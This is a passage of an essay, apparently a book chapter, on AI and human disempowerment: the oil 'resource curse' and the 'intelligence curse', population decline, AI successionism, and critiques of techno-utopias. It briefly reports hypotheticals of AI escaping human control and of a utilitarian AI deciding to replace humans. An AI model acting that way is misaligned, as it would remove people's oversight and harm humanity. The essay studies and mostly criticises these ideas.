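Ross considered several reasons why oil might have this effect. Governments with oil can tax people lightly, so people have less reason to demand a say in how the money is spent. They can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, or spend more on police and soldiers. Growth based on oil may also fail to bring the social changes that tend to produce democracy. The AI argument relies heavily on the tax explanation, and Ross found some support for it: governments that got more of their revenue from taxes on people, companies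 and sales were more democratic. But when he added taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil fell by only 17%, so by this crude test most of the effect comes from something other than taxation.

Weak institutions might instead explain the whole pattern. Some countries may have had such institutions long before they produced oil, and this could have kept them both autocratic and dependent on oil. A fixed-effects model reduces this problem by comparing each country with itself at different times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he ran one, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

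Haber and Menaldo (2011) developed this weakness into a full challenge in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Using data from 1800 to 2006, they tested whether countries became less democratic as their resource wealth grew, and found no general tendency to do so. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they concluded that 45 had either benefited or shown no effect, and that resources might have harmed the other eight.

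Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries have very little to do with oil. Nobody produced any before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four countries produced a significant amount. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and the money began to reach the state. Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's data and fixed-effects models, but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, and found a strong effect after that date. Oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 the other countries did so at more than twice the oil producers' rate.

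They also objected that a count of 53 resource-rich countries shows little without a comparison group. Many of these countries became more democratic, but countries without oil moved further toward democracy in the same period. Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but both objections seem right. The timing is relevant to AI because it suggests that a valuable resource helps autocrats only when the government gets the money. If AI companies kept most of their profits out of governments' reach, governments would still need other taxpayers.

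Even the later effect may be mostly regional. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, find it overwhelmingly among the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think the small principalities on the peninsula's eastern shore distort the results through survivorship bias, the error of judging only from cases that lasted. Once they correct for this bias, they find no evidence that oil hinders democracy. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. Smith and Waldner also suggest that oil has recently helped some new democracies survive.

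Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, was more confident. He cited an analysis that combined 29 studies and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. But the studies he reviewed mostly support the claim that oil keeps existing autocracies in power. The results are mixed on whether oil turns democracies into autocracies, and some studies find that it makes democracies more stable. Oil states therefore give weaker support than the phrase "resource curse" suggests for the worry that AI will make democratic governments stop listening to their citizens.

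Norway is the best-known counterexample. Its government taxes oil profits at a marginal rate of 78%, owns stakes in many fields and puts the proceeds in a national fund. According to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* (2025), the fund was worth about 19,800 billion kroner at the end of 2024. Norway's Ministry of Energy estimated in *Revised national budget 2026* (May 2026) that oil and gas would bring the state another 686 billion kroner that year. A rule limits how much of the fund the government may spend, and that spending helps pay for the welfare state.

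Norway shows that a government with good institutions can receive enormous sums that don't come from its citizens' work and still serve them well. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials and a free press before anyone found oil there. The state also still depends on its people, since only about 30% of its revenue comes from oil and its hospitals need staff. It is harder to say whether good institutions could withstand a machine that provided the windfall and also replaced the nurses, tax officials and soldiers.

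### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) apply the oil comparison to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments and companies will lose their incentive to invest in people once AI can do the work they need done. In their account, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Software companies give their programmers free meals because the programmers could work elsewhere.

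AI would resemble oil because it takes huge amounts of capital, and a few companies and countries would probably control it. But Drago and Laine expect AI's effect to be stronger. Oil states still need people to run things, but states with AI and robots might not. Oil also runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries and educate people to work in them. AI's owners would have less reason to do so, because AI doesn't run out and keeps improving.

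A common objection is that parents will always want a human teacher for their children. Drago and Laine agree that parents will want one, but ask who would pay. If educated children no longer grow into valuable taxpayers, the state has less reason to fund schools, and parents without wages can't fund them either. This argument is persuasive for an autocracy that funds schools only as an investment, but in a democracy parents also vote for schools because they love their children.

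Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. Oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries came to depend on taxes from AI companies as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. These shares are easy to track, but a fairly high one doesn't by itself mean that a government neglects its citizens, since Norway gets 30% of its revenue from oil and doesn't neglect its own.

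The most revealing comparison, taken from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each had a single ruler for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Most people there stayed in abject poverty while the president's circle took the money.

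Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so something else must explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend oil money on welfare to keep the population quiet, as most of the Gulf monarchies, Oman especially, have done. Their spending counts against a simple version of the intelligence curse, because people with little economic value to their government still got clinics and schools.

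Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who gives in to threats can later break the deal, and that AI surveillance and armed drones would make revolt much less of a threat. They conclude that autocracies with labour-replacing AI would suffer the curse, and that democracy is probably necessary to avoid it. Their conclusion depends more on a forecast about weapons and surveillance than on the evidence from oil states, which can't test that forecast.

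Their example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weaker evidence. The country has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, and an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But untapped minerals have brought the government no money that could free it from depending on its citizens, and decades of war explain the country's poverty more directly. Ross's 2015 review also found that petroleum was the only resource that studies consistently linked with less democracy and worse institutions.

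Drago and Laine mainly worry that governments will stop paying for people's welfare, but most of the oil research, including the work of Ross and his critics, is about whether governments became democratic. A government can improve people's welfare without being democratic, as in Oman, where an absolute ruler cut child deaths faster than almost any other government in the world.

Drago and Laine base their two remedies on countries that escaped the resource curse. The first is to build institutions strong enough to share out the proceeds, as Norway did, and the second is to keep human labour at the centre of the economy, so that nobody can do without it. They admit that oil states diversify because their oil is finite, and that governments with AI would have much less reason to diversify. They also think a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind rivals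 that didn't.

A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* raised a different objection, that AI able to automate a whole economy would already be able to escape control and get rid of us, which would be a much bigger problem than lost jobs. If that is right, the curse would never have time to develop. The curse matters most if engineers succeed in making powerful AI obey its owners, because the owners would then be free to neglect everyone else.

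### Dying out with nobody killed

A population that had lost its influence could also die out slowly, but most discussions of AI and extinction concern killing.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. Its five categories depend on who intended the killing: nobody, a state, another institution, individuals or the AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the earliest one on the list.

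Stories illustrate the categories. In the story about states, armies give AI control of their drones and program them to retaliate when an enemy crosses a line, and a small violation escalates into a war that almost nobody survives. In the story about institutions, a robotics company fighting its own government releases a deadly pathogen and tries to use the vaccine to bargain. The stories are for people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they don't estimate how likely that is.

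Their unintentional story is close to gradual disempowerment. People befriend robots, and governments grant the robots legal rights. Robots then take over most work, become the economy's main customers, and eventually outnumber human voters, who keep the vote but lose their majority. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than farming it. Humans protest, but they have no economic or political power left, and most of them starve. The dates are hard to believe, since robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. The order of events is more interesting, because it takes away protections that horses never had.

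Critch and Tsimerman call their five categories exhaustive, and for killings they are. But they leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because, they say, killings are more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. They apologise in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing. So although preventing all five kinds of killing is necessary for human survival, as they say, it isn't sufficient.

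Simple arithmetic shows how a species could dwindle without any of them. A population replaces itself if women have about 2.1 children each on average. The extra tenth makes up for the children who die young and for the slightly higher number of boys at birth. If women have 1.4 children each, every generation is two-thirds the size of the one before. After n generations, a population that started at 10 billion has shrunk to

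10 billion × (1.4 / 2.1)ⁿ

If a generation lasts 30 years, the population falls below a million after about 680 years. At 0.7 children per woman, each generation is a third the size of the last, and the same fall takes about 250 years.

| Years from the start | 1.4 children per woman | 0.7 children per woman |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 90 | 3 billion | 370 million |
| 150 | 1.3 billion | 41 million |
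| 300 | 173 million | 169,000 |
| 600 | 3 million | 3 |

The dwindling population in the first section fell from eight billion to a few million in two hundred years. Without early deaths, that would require a birth rate of about 0.7 children per woman throughout the period. This is extremely low for a world average, though South Korea's rate was close to it in 2023.

A population of a million is also far from extinction. There were probably fewer humans than that for long stretches of prehistory. At 1.4 children per woman, it would take roughly another thousand years to fall to one person, and the projection becomes unreliable well before then, because the birth rate among a few thousand people needn't match the average among billions.

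The weakest assumption is that everyone keeps having the same small number of children for centuries. Suppose 1% of the 10 billion people belong to a group whose women have three children each, their descendants stay in the group and have as many, and all other women have 1.4. The population falls to about 1.7 billion after 180 years and then starts to rise, because by then half of all people belong to the group. It passes 10 billion again within 400 years.

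This rescue works only if enough of the children stay. A group averaging three children per woman grows only if more than 70% of them stay rather than leave and adopt their neighbours' habits, because replacement takes about 2.1 children per woman. Religious communities with large families have sometimes kept enough of their children and sometimes not. But extinction would require every such group in the world to fail and no new one to take its place.

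Governments could also try to raise the birth rate. Returning it to 2.1 at any point would eventually stop the fall, though the population would settle at its reduced size. In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso warn that birth rates may not recover on their own, and they argue for stabilising the population without forcing anyone to have children. Policies to encourage births have had limited success so far, but a decline over 680 years gives more than twenty generations a chance to find better ones.

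None of this would happen soon. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and still be about 10.2 billion in 2100. The table therefore begins roughly where that projection ends and illustrates what a constant birth rate would do to population.

AI might lower birth rates if people chose artificial companions over partners they would otherwise have had children with. Falling birth rates can't show that this is happening, because in many rich countries they dropped below replacement decades before AI companions existed. A lonely person who becomes attached to an AI companion might not have had a family anyway. To measure the effect, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without AI companions for years and compare how often they formed couples and had children. AI could also raise birth rates if it took over enough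 housework and childcare to make a third child seem manageable.

Fewer births could also weaken people's bargaining power. Workers can usually get higher pay when they are scarce, as many surviving labourers did after the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. But an employer that can buy AI instead doesn't need to raise wages, and a shortage of young workers gives it a reason to automate sooner. A shrinking population could therefore lose influence faster than a stable one, even if it never came near extinction.

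But losing power over their government and economy wouldn't necessarily stop people from having children, and many powerless populations have grown. For erasure to end in extinction without killing, people everywhere would have to keep choosing small families, or be unable to support larger ones, for hundreds of years.

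## Proposals that AI should succeed humanity

In the cases described so far, people lose their place without anyone wanting it. Some technologists and philosophers would accept that loss, or even welcome it, if AI carried on in humanity's place. Journalists have started to call them AI successionists. They disagree about whether humans would die out, retire or merge with the machines.

### From mind children to a worthy successor

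Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea its best-known image in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which described intelligent robots as our descendants, inheriting our culture but not our genes. In a later book, *Robot*, he wrote that we should give them every advantage and bow out once we could no longer contribute. But he also imagined a way for people to join them. In *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon copies a patient's brain into a computer, layer by layer, while the patient stays awake.

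Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is probably the most famous successionist, but he doesn't seem to have published the case himself, and everything public about his reasons comes from other people, including Elon Musk. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) hearing Page and Musk argue about succession at a party. Page defended digital minds as the natural next step in cosmic evolution and called Musk a "speciesist", meaning someone prejudiced in favour of his own species. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) dates the accusation to 2015.

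Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (the training of AI by trial and reward), has publicly stated his view on succession many times. He argued in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that succession is inevitable, based on four premises: nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

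The fourth premise is the weakest. Physicists designed the atom bomb, but politicians who couldn't have designed it took charge of it. The gap between a superintelligence and a politician might be so large that this comparison fails, but the premise needs that extra argument. Even if all four premises are true, Sutton's conclusion doesn't require humans to die out, because he counts "augmented humans" among the possible successors.

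Sutton also thinks people should feel good about AI succeeding humanity. He told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to be horrified by them. Patel accepted Sutton's four premises but objected that kinship is not enough reason to welcome a successor, since nobody would hand the Nazis the future just because they were human. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over what happens, and that the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Even if both are true, people with little say in how their country is run usually want more say.

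Sutton was blunter in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), where he told a journalist that biological extinction wasn't the point because our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". In the same article, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio responded to Page and Sutton, calling this "playing dice with humanity's future" and saying governments should make it a crime. Sutton has not moved from this position, and the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, describes AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and opposes centralised control based on fear.

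The British philosopher Nick Land wrote in the 1990s that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". In June 2026 the philosopher Vincent Lê published an essay about him in the magazine *Aeon*. According to the passages in Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), Land believes that capitalism is on course to create an artificial superintelligence and drive our species extinct. Mind Matters (2026) includes Lê's explanation that Land finds this joyous because he cares about knowing reality as it is, without a human viewpoint, and thinks people can best help by standing aside. Land doesn't claim that the change would be good for anyone, so asking what humans would get out of it misses his point.

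VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes a San Francisco party where the musician Grimes and the political writer Curtis Yarvin came to honour Land. But Lê thinks many people who use Land's word "accelerationism" have dropped his central idea and want technology to bring back conservative human traditions.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is the main organiser among the successionists. He argues that the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor". In a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. This standard is demanding, but the definition doesn't specify whose preference counts, so it is unclear whether an AI would be worthy if one engineer gladly preferred it and a billion other people didn't.

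### The movement in 2026

Faggella has held "Worthy Successor" symposia in San Francisco, which about 100 people attended, and at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The Vox reporter Sigal Samuel attended the second on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, as were staff of think tanks that shape American AI policy.

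Over drinks, one guest, a biologist, said that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, though only a select group of people would make the transition. Another guest, a researcher from a major AI company, didn't mind if no humans survived. He said that because AI systems learn from human writing, the human spirit would in some sense live on.

Samuel describes successionism as highly influential and connects it to effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", Garry Tan of the start-up programme Y Combinator put "e/acc" in his social media profile, and Sam Altman told Verdon online that Verdon couldn't "outaccelerate" him.

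This is good evidence that successionists know important people, but weaker evidence that those people share their views. Many investors like e/acc because it opposes regulation, and Altman's post reads like a joke between competitors. Attending a symposium doesn't imply agreement either. Brad Carson, a former congressman, spoke at the New York event in favour of keeping AI as a tool. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also describes successionist ideas as gaining momentum, but it cites Samuel for this, so it adds no separate evidence. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers in a way that would show how many agree with successionism.

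Successionism may spread for reasons unrelated to its merits. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people who build AI while believing it might end humanity are under severe mental strain, and are drawn to any story in which they are heroes and the future turns out well. Successionism is one such story, though "I'm helping the good guys to get there first" is more common. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether successionism is true, and people who would rather not be replaced also have a motive for rejecting it.

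In public, the heads of AI companies reject the idea. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* recounts a dispute from autumn 2026, in which Axios cited unnamed sources to report a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he believed people should surrender their free will to AI, and said that democratic processes must govern it. The reported view and his reply are compatible, since a democracy could vote to delegate some decisions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

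### The argument from the value of minds

Successionists often appeal to cosmic evolution, but a universe that tends towards greater intelligence (if it does) gives nobody a duty to help. They have a better argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. What matters morally is minds and their experiences. Which species a mind belongs to doesn't matter in itself.
2. Artificial minds could have experiences as good as ours or better, and there could be far more of them.
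3. So a future that belonged to them could contain more value than one that humans kept for themselves.
4. We should prefer the future with more value, even if it contains no humans.

The first step has a long history in philosophy. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes Nick Bostrom's 2001 remark that "Substrate is morally irrelevant". It would be wrong to torture a friendly alien that felt pain as we do, and its different DNA wouldn't make this any less wrong, as most people would probably agree.

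The second step depends on whether AI systems can be conscious, which nobody knows how to test. An AI that writes movingly about its joys has learned from billions of human sentences about joy, so its writing is weak evidence that it feels any. If AI systems feel nothing, a handover would leave nothing of value. Faggella describes consciousness as a flame that humanity carries like a torch, so he should be especially worried that AI successors can't be conscious.

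Doubt about whether the machines would be conscious doesn't easily defeat the argument, though. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that they would be, but if they were, their future would contain 100 times as much happiness as ours. The expected value is 10% of 100, or ten times what we would have without them. Somebody who simply maximises expected value should let the machines replace us, even with a 90% chance of a universe without consciousness.

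But anyone who reasons this way should also be willing to wait. If the future could last ten million years, a thousand years spent working out which machines are conscious would use up 0.01% of it. Bostrom similarly argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian, a small improvement in the odds of a good future is worth an enormous delay. So this reasoning does not support the rush that e/acc wants.

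The machines might also be conscious and miserable. *The History of AI Rights Research* describes how the writer Brian Tomasik warned in 2011 that future powers could run simulations and programs that suffer. Creating a hundred times as many minds could multiply the misery a hundredfold, so step 2 requires some reason to expect their lives to go well.

### Does more value justify replacing anyone?

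Even if the machines would be conscious and happy, steps 3 and 4 don't show that they have to replace humans, because both could exist. The Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so machines that left it to us could use nearly all the rest. A strict utilitarian might still want the machines to have the Earth's share, but the extra happiness would be tiny compared with what they already had, and getting it would mean destroying billions of people who want to live.

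*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a powerful utilitarian AI that decides humans take up too much space and energy, and replaces them because that is the most efficient way to produce pleasure. This theory is more worrying in a machine than in a philosopher, because a person would probably hesitate and wonder if the theory was wrong, while a machine might not.

Many moral theories forbid killing people to make way for digital minds, no matter how many would be created. They also forbid a surgeon from killing a healthy patient to save five others. The case for replacing people is weaker still because, unlike the five patients, the digital minds don't yet exist, and nobody is deprived if they are never built. A total utilitarian rejects this last point, counting possible lives much like actual ones, so the dispute depends partly on whether one accepts total utilitarianism.

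*Eigenism* (2026) tries to rule out replacement in a different way. It accepts that AI systems could have moral weight but ties this weight to how much an individual adds to its community, as measured by the Shapley value from game theory. This value is the average amount a member adds on joining, taken over every order in which the group's members could have joined.

Suppose a village gains 100 units of benefit from having a translator. A single translator gets credit for all 100. With two identical translators, each gets 50, because whoever joins second adds nothing. With a thousand copies, each gets 0.1 and the total is still 100. So nobody could outweigh humanity just by running more copies of the same program. *Eigenism* concludes that AIs should join society slowly and have little autonomy until they become part of it.

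The formula also applies to people. If an AI could translate as well as the original human translator, her weight would drop from 100 to 50 too. This is uncomfortably close to the disempowerment argument, in which people lose their protection because they are no longer needed. The formula also seems wrong about isolated people, since a hermit who contributes nothing to anybody still suffers if somebody hurts him.

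### What would count as a voluntary handover

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. That is an important condition, but successionists and their critics often talk past each other because "succession" covers at least these futures:

- **A voluntary fading-out.** People choose to have few or no children, live out their lives, and leave the world to machines.
- **A forced replacement.** Machines, or people using them, kill or displace humans who want to stay.
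- **A shared future.** Humans, altered humans and machines live alongside each other, perhaps with machines making most of the large decisions.

It is unfair to accuse Sutton of wanting AI to replace humanity against its will. But a successionist who defends only voluntary replacement hasn't answered the worry, raised by one reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, that "AI replacment won't be voluntary".

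A fading-out can be voluntary because each couple decides for itself whether to have children. But humanity would fade away entirely only if no group anywhere kept having large families, as the arithmetic of birth rates showed. A fully voluntary extinction is therefore possible in principle but very unlikely, and anyone who expects extinction soon should say what happens to the people who refuse.

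A handover of power to AI can't be a private decision, because an AI system that sets the laws sets them for the people who voted against it too. In a democracy, an outvoted minority can try again at the next election. A permanent handover would remove that chance, including for people not yet born. Most political systems require more than a bare majority for much smaller changes.

Sutton's condition is also hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable. If succession will happen whatever people think, they can accept or resent it but can't refuse it. He could reply that only the broad outcome is fixed and that people can still choose its terms. In that case the terms are the important part, and we learn little about them from the claim that succession is inevitable.

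Some people defend only a limited kind of successionism. In a discussion of *Alignment and Succession*, a series critical of the idea, one reader objects to ruling out every form of it now. The objection is reasonable, because nobody today can know what people a million years from now will want to become, and a succession they chose over thousands of years would have little in common with one that a few companies brought about by 2035.

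### Is loyalty to humans a prejudice?

The term "speciesism" in Page's charge comes from the debate about animals. Philosophers such as Peter Singer use it to mean giving a being's suffering less weight merely because the being belongs to another species. They compare it to racism, in which people discount the suffering of those with a different skin colour. If a machine could suffer as much as a person, ignoring its suffering would be the same kind of mistake.

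A person can count everyone's suffering equally and still object to being replaced. Parents who spend their savings on their own daughter aren't claiming that other children matter less. They would be wrong to harm another child to help her, but few people would say they must give her up because the neighbours' son is happier. By the same reasoning, humans must not torture conscious machines, but they may refuse to be replaced by them.

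This appeal to loyalty won't satisfy everybody, because racists have also described themselves as loyal to their own kind. One difference is that racists usually want to take something from other people or keep them down, while someone who opposes replacement by machines only wants humanity to continue. The two cases become more alike if humanity can continue only by controlling conscious machines forever. Sutton raised a similar concern in 2023, when he cautioned against keeping AI agents in an inferior position, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* A simple way to avoid that problem is not to build conscious machines.

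Samuel, much like Finneron-Burns, answers that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This reply helps against Land, whose account of the universe doesn't require anyone to care about it. It is weaker against step 1, because a conscious machine would also be someone and could be just as valuable to itself.

The comparison with children supports the successionists' case less than they think. Parents pass on their house and their business mainly because they are going to die anyway, and most would object to dying in order to pass them on.

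### Does utopia require extinction?

In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), the critic Adam Kirsch compares transhumanists, who want technology to change human nature and carry reason out into space, with their apparent opposites, radical environmentalists who think the planet would be better off without us. According to Commonweal's summary of the book, he argues that both groups welcome the end of humanity's reign.

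The end of humanity's "reign" could mean extinction, or only that people stop dominating the planet while still living on it in large numbers. The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review of the book, notes that it isn't clear whether all of Kirsch's environmentalists want literal extinction or only the collapse of today's civilisation. Both groups believe the future can be good without us, but this doesn't make them allies, because they want opposite things afterwards. The environmentalists want forests and whales to recover with no successor in charge, while the other group wants intelligence to spread across the galaxy.

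Torres argues that many technological utopias would end our species even if everything went to plan. In Salon (2023), Torres describes a vision in which people re-engineer humanity and fill space with trillions of "happy" beings. If those beings replaced *Homo sapiens*, the result would be terminal extinction in Torres's sense, even if they were happy. Torres regards people who hope for this, including some who campaign against extinction, as pro-extinctionist.

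In a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman guessed that humans could either be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* concludes that merging, his best case, would also mean human extinction. It reasons that Altman expects two rival species to fight for dominance and that a machine can't become a biological human, so people would have to become digital.

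This goes further than what Altman wrote. He said a merge could take many forms, including electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. Someone with electrodes in their brain is still human. But he has also called uploading our brains the "full-on-crazy version" and said he would love it. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he has since written that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". He may have changed his mind, or he may not see a merge as replacement.

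Most transhumanists would say Torres has misread them, because they want people to have the option of enhancement and don't want anyone to be replaced. The Transhumanist Declaration, which the organisation Humanity+ adopted in its current form in 2009, favours wide personal choice over enhancement technologies. In an essay quoted in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, Bostrom imagines someone who feels stronger than ever on their 170th birthday, a case in which the person is enhanced but not succeeded by anyone. *Transhumanism and AI* adds that people who love technology founded the field of AI safety to prevent extinction.

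The reply works for many of Torres's targets. If every living person chose to become posthuman, *Homo sapiens* would end without anyone dying, and it is hard to say who would have a complaint. If only some chose it, the rest would still be *Homo sapiens*, so the species would not be extinct. Torres therefore also needs to claim that the people who declined would not survive.

Arc reports a subtler version of the charge, from Torres. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to halt the most advanced AI work because they think it would kill everyone, but Torres points out that they still believe a safe superintelligence would eventually be desirable, perhaps after humans have re-engineered themselves. This shows that they disagree with some successionists mainly about timing and safety, but not that they want anybody to die out, since a safe superintelligence could look after people who had not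 re-engineered themselves.

The further claim isn't absurd, though, because an option can become a requirement when other people take it up. If half the surgeons in a city had implants that halved their error rate, patients would ask for those surgeons, and hospitals would soon stop hiring the others. A surgeon could still refuse the implant but would have to find other work. If the same thing happened in every job, unaltered people would depend on enhanced people or machines for what they needed. For the choice to stay real, people who turned enhancement down would need an income and legal rights that didn't depend on keeping up.

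## Who is left out of imagined utopias

Pictures of an enhanced future rarely include the surgeon who turned down the implant. Utopias usually leave out people who don't fit, according to Monika Bielskyte, a futures consultant who worked on the film *Black Panther: Wakanda Forever*. She told Salon that marginalised people "literally don't exist in utopias". She thinks science fiction has mostly put them in dystopias, where audiences often take their presence as a sign that something has gone wrong.

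Bielskyte uses disability as one example. Many writers assume that a perfect society would have solved disability, so they leave out wheelchair users, whose presence would suggest that the society wasn't perfect yet. More than a billion people are disabled today, and Bielskyte asks what happened to them if none are left in the utopia, and whether somebody killed them or stopped them from being born.

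A less sinister explanation for the absence of disabled people is that doctors cured them. Vaccines saved millions of children from paralysis by polio, and few people would object to a future without polio. But some disabled people don't want a cure. Many Deaf people who sign see themselves as a community with its own language, and they would mourn its loss even if every child in it had gained hearing. A cure also can't explain the absence of most of the other groups Bielskyte has in mind. Being gay or Black isn't an illness, so if an imagined future has no gay or Black people, either a crime eliminated them or the author carelessly left them out.

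Carelessness is probably more common. The scholar De Witt Douglas Kilgore found that people of colour were missing from mid-twentieth-century American space utopias, with no explanation of where they had gone.

Bielskyte exempts the most recent utopias, but her claim still seems too sweeping. *Star Trek* had a Black communications officer in 1966, and its sequel had a blind chief engineer, Geordi La Forge. In a 1992 episode, he visits a genetically planned colony whose founders would have destroyed him as an embryo, which is roughly Bielskyte's point. She doesn't give a count showing how rare such characters are.

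She also worries about the effect on artists. Those who as children saw people like themselves only in dystopias often write dystopias themselves, and may struggle to imagine a future in which their own community does well.

### Robots in white plastic

A utopia with robots doesn't need human cleaners, nannies or cooks, so their absence is easier to overlook. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Dihal examined humanoid robots, chatbots and voice assistants, stock images, and film and television, all from the English-speaking West. They concluded that people mostly portray intelligent machines as white in colour, White in ethnicity, or both.

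Two Google searches for stock images were run on 13 April 2020, using an anonymous browser so that search history wouldn't affect the results. The top results for "artificial intelligence" included two pictures of human hands, both White, and two of humanoid robots, both white. Adding the word "robot" made the results even more one-sided. In films, White actors play the Terminator, RoboCop and the androids of *Blade Runner*, and voice the computers in *2001* and *Her*.

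People readily assign a race to a robot with human skin tones. Cave and Dihal cite an experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recoloured pictures of a robot to match the skin of White or Black people, then asked participants what race it was. Between 53% and 70% named the race that matched the colour, while 7% to 20% chose "does not apply". White plastic might have nothing to do with race, since fridges are white too, so people may not assign a race to a robot made of it.

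One explanation for why intelligent machines are imagined as White is that White designers treat White as the default. Cave and Dihal think this is insufficient, because Western science fiction has often given aliens East Asian or Caribbean features. They also argue that Western culture associates intelligence, professional work and power with White people, and so imagines a clever machine as White.

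Cave and Dihal's third explanation is that White AI allows a "full erasure of people of colour from the White utopian imaginary". In wealthy homes, women of colour do much of the work that robots are supposed to take over. If a White robot did it, a White family could live at ease without dealing with anyone of another race. Their most direct evidence is the media scholar Jennifer Rhee's observation that advertisements for household robots show White middle-class families enjoying their leisure.

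Cave and Dihal acknowledge that their method is interpretive. They ran two searches on one day and chose films as examples without counting a sample. The utopia explanation also needs evidence about the people around the robot, because the robot's colour doesn't show who else is depicted. This explanation, in which robots are servants, is in some tension with their second, in which robots are White because people imagine them as superiors. Both could be true of different robots, but a theory that predicts both White masters and White servants is hard to disprove.

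Some films also have more variety than a list of White leads suggests. In *Ex Machina*, an actor of Japanese descent plays Kyoko, the inventor's servant, who is a robot too and never speaks. But Cave and Dihal's later paper *Race and AI* argues that portrayals can vary without being diverse, because White characters get a wide range of roles and people of colour get a few stereotyped ones.

### The TESCREAL critique

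The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace Silicon Valley's utopias to a set of beliefs for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, lists them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four look forward to enhanced or artificial minds, often spread through space. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

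Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they think eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread among people building AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon became president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

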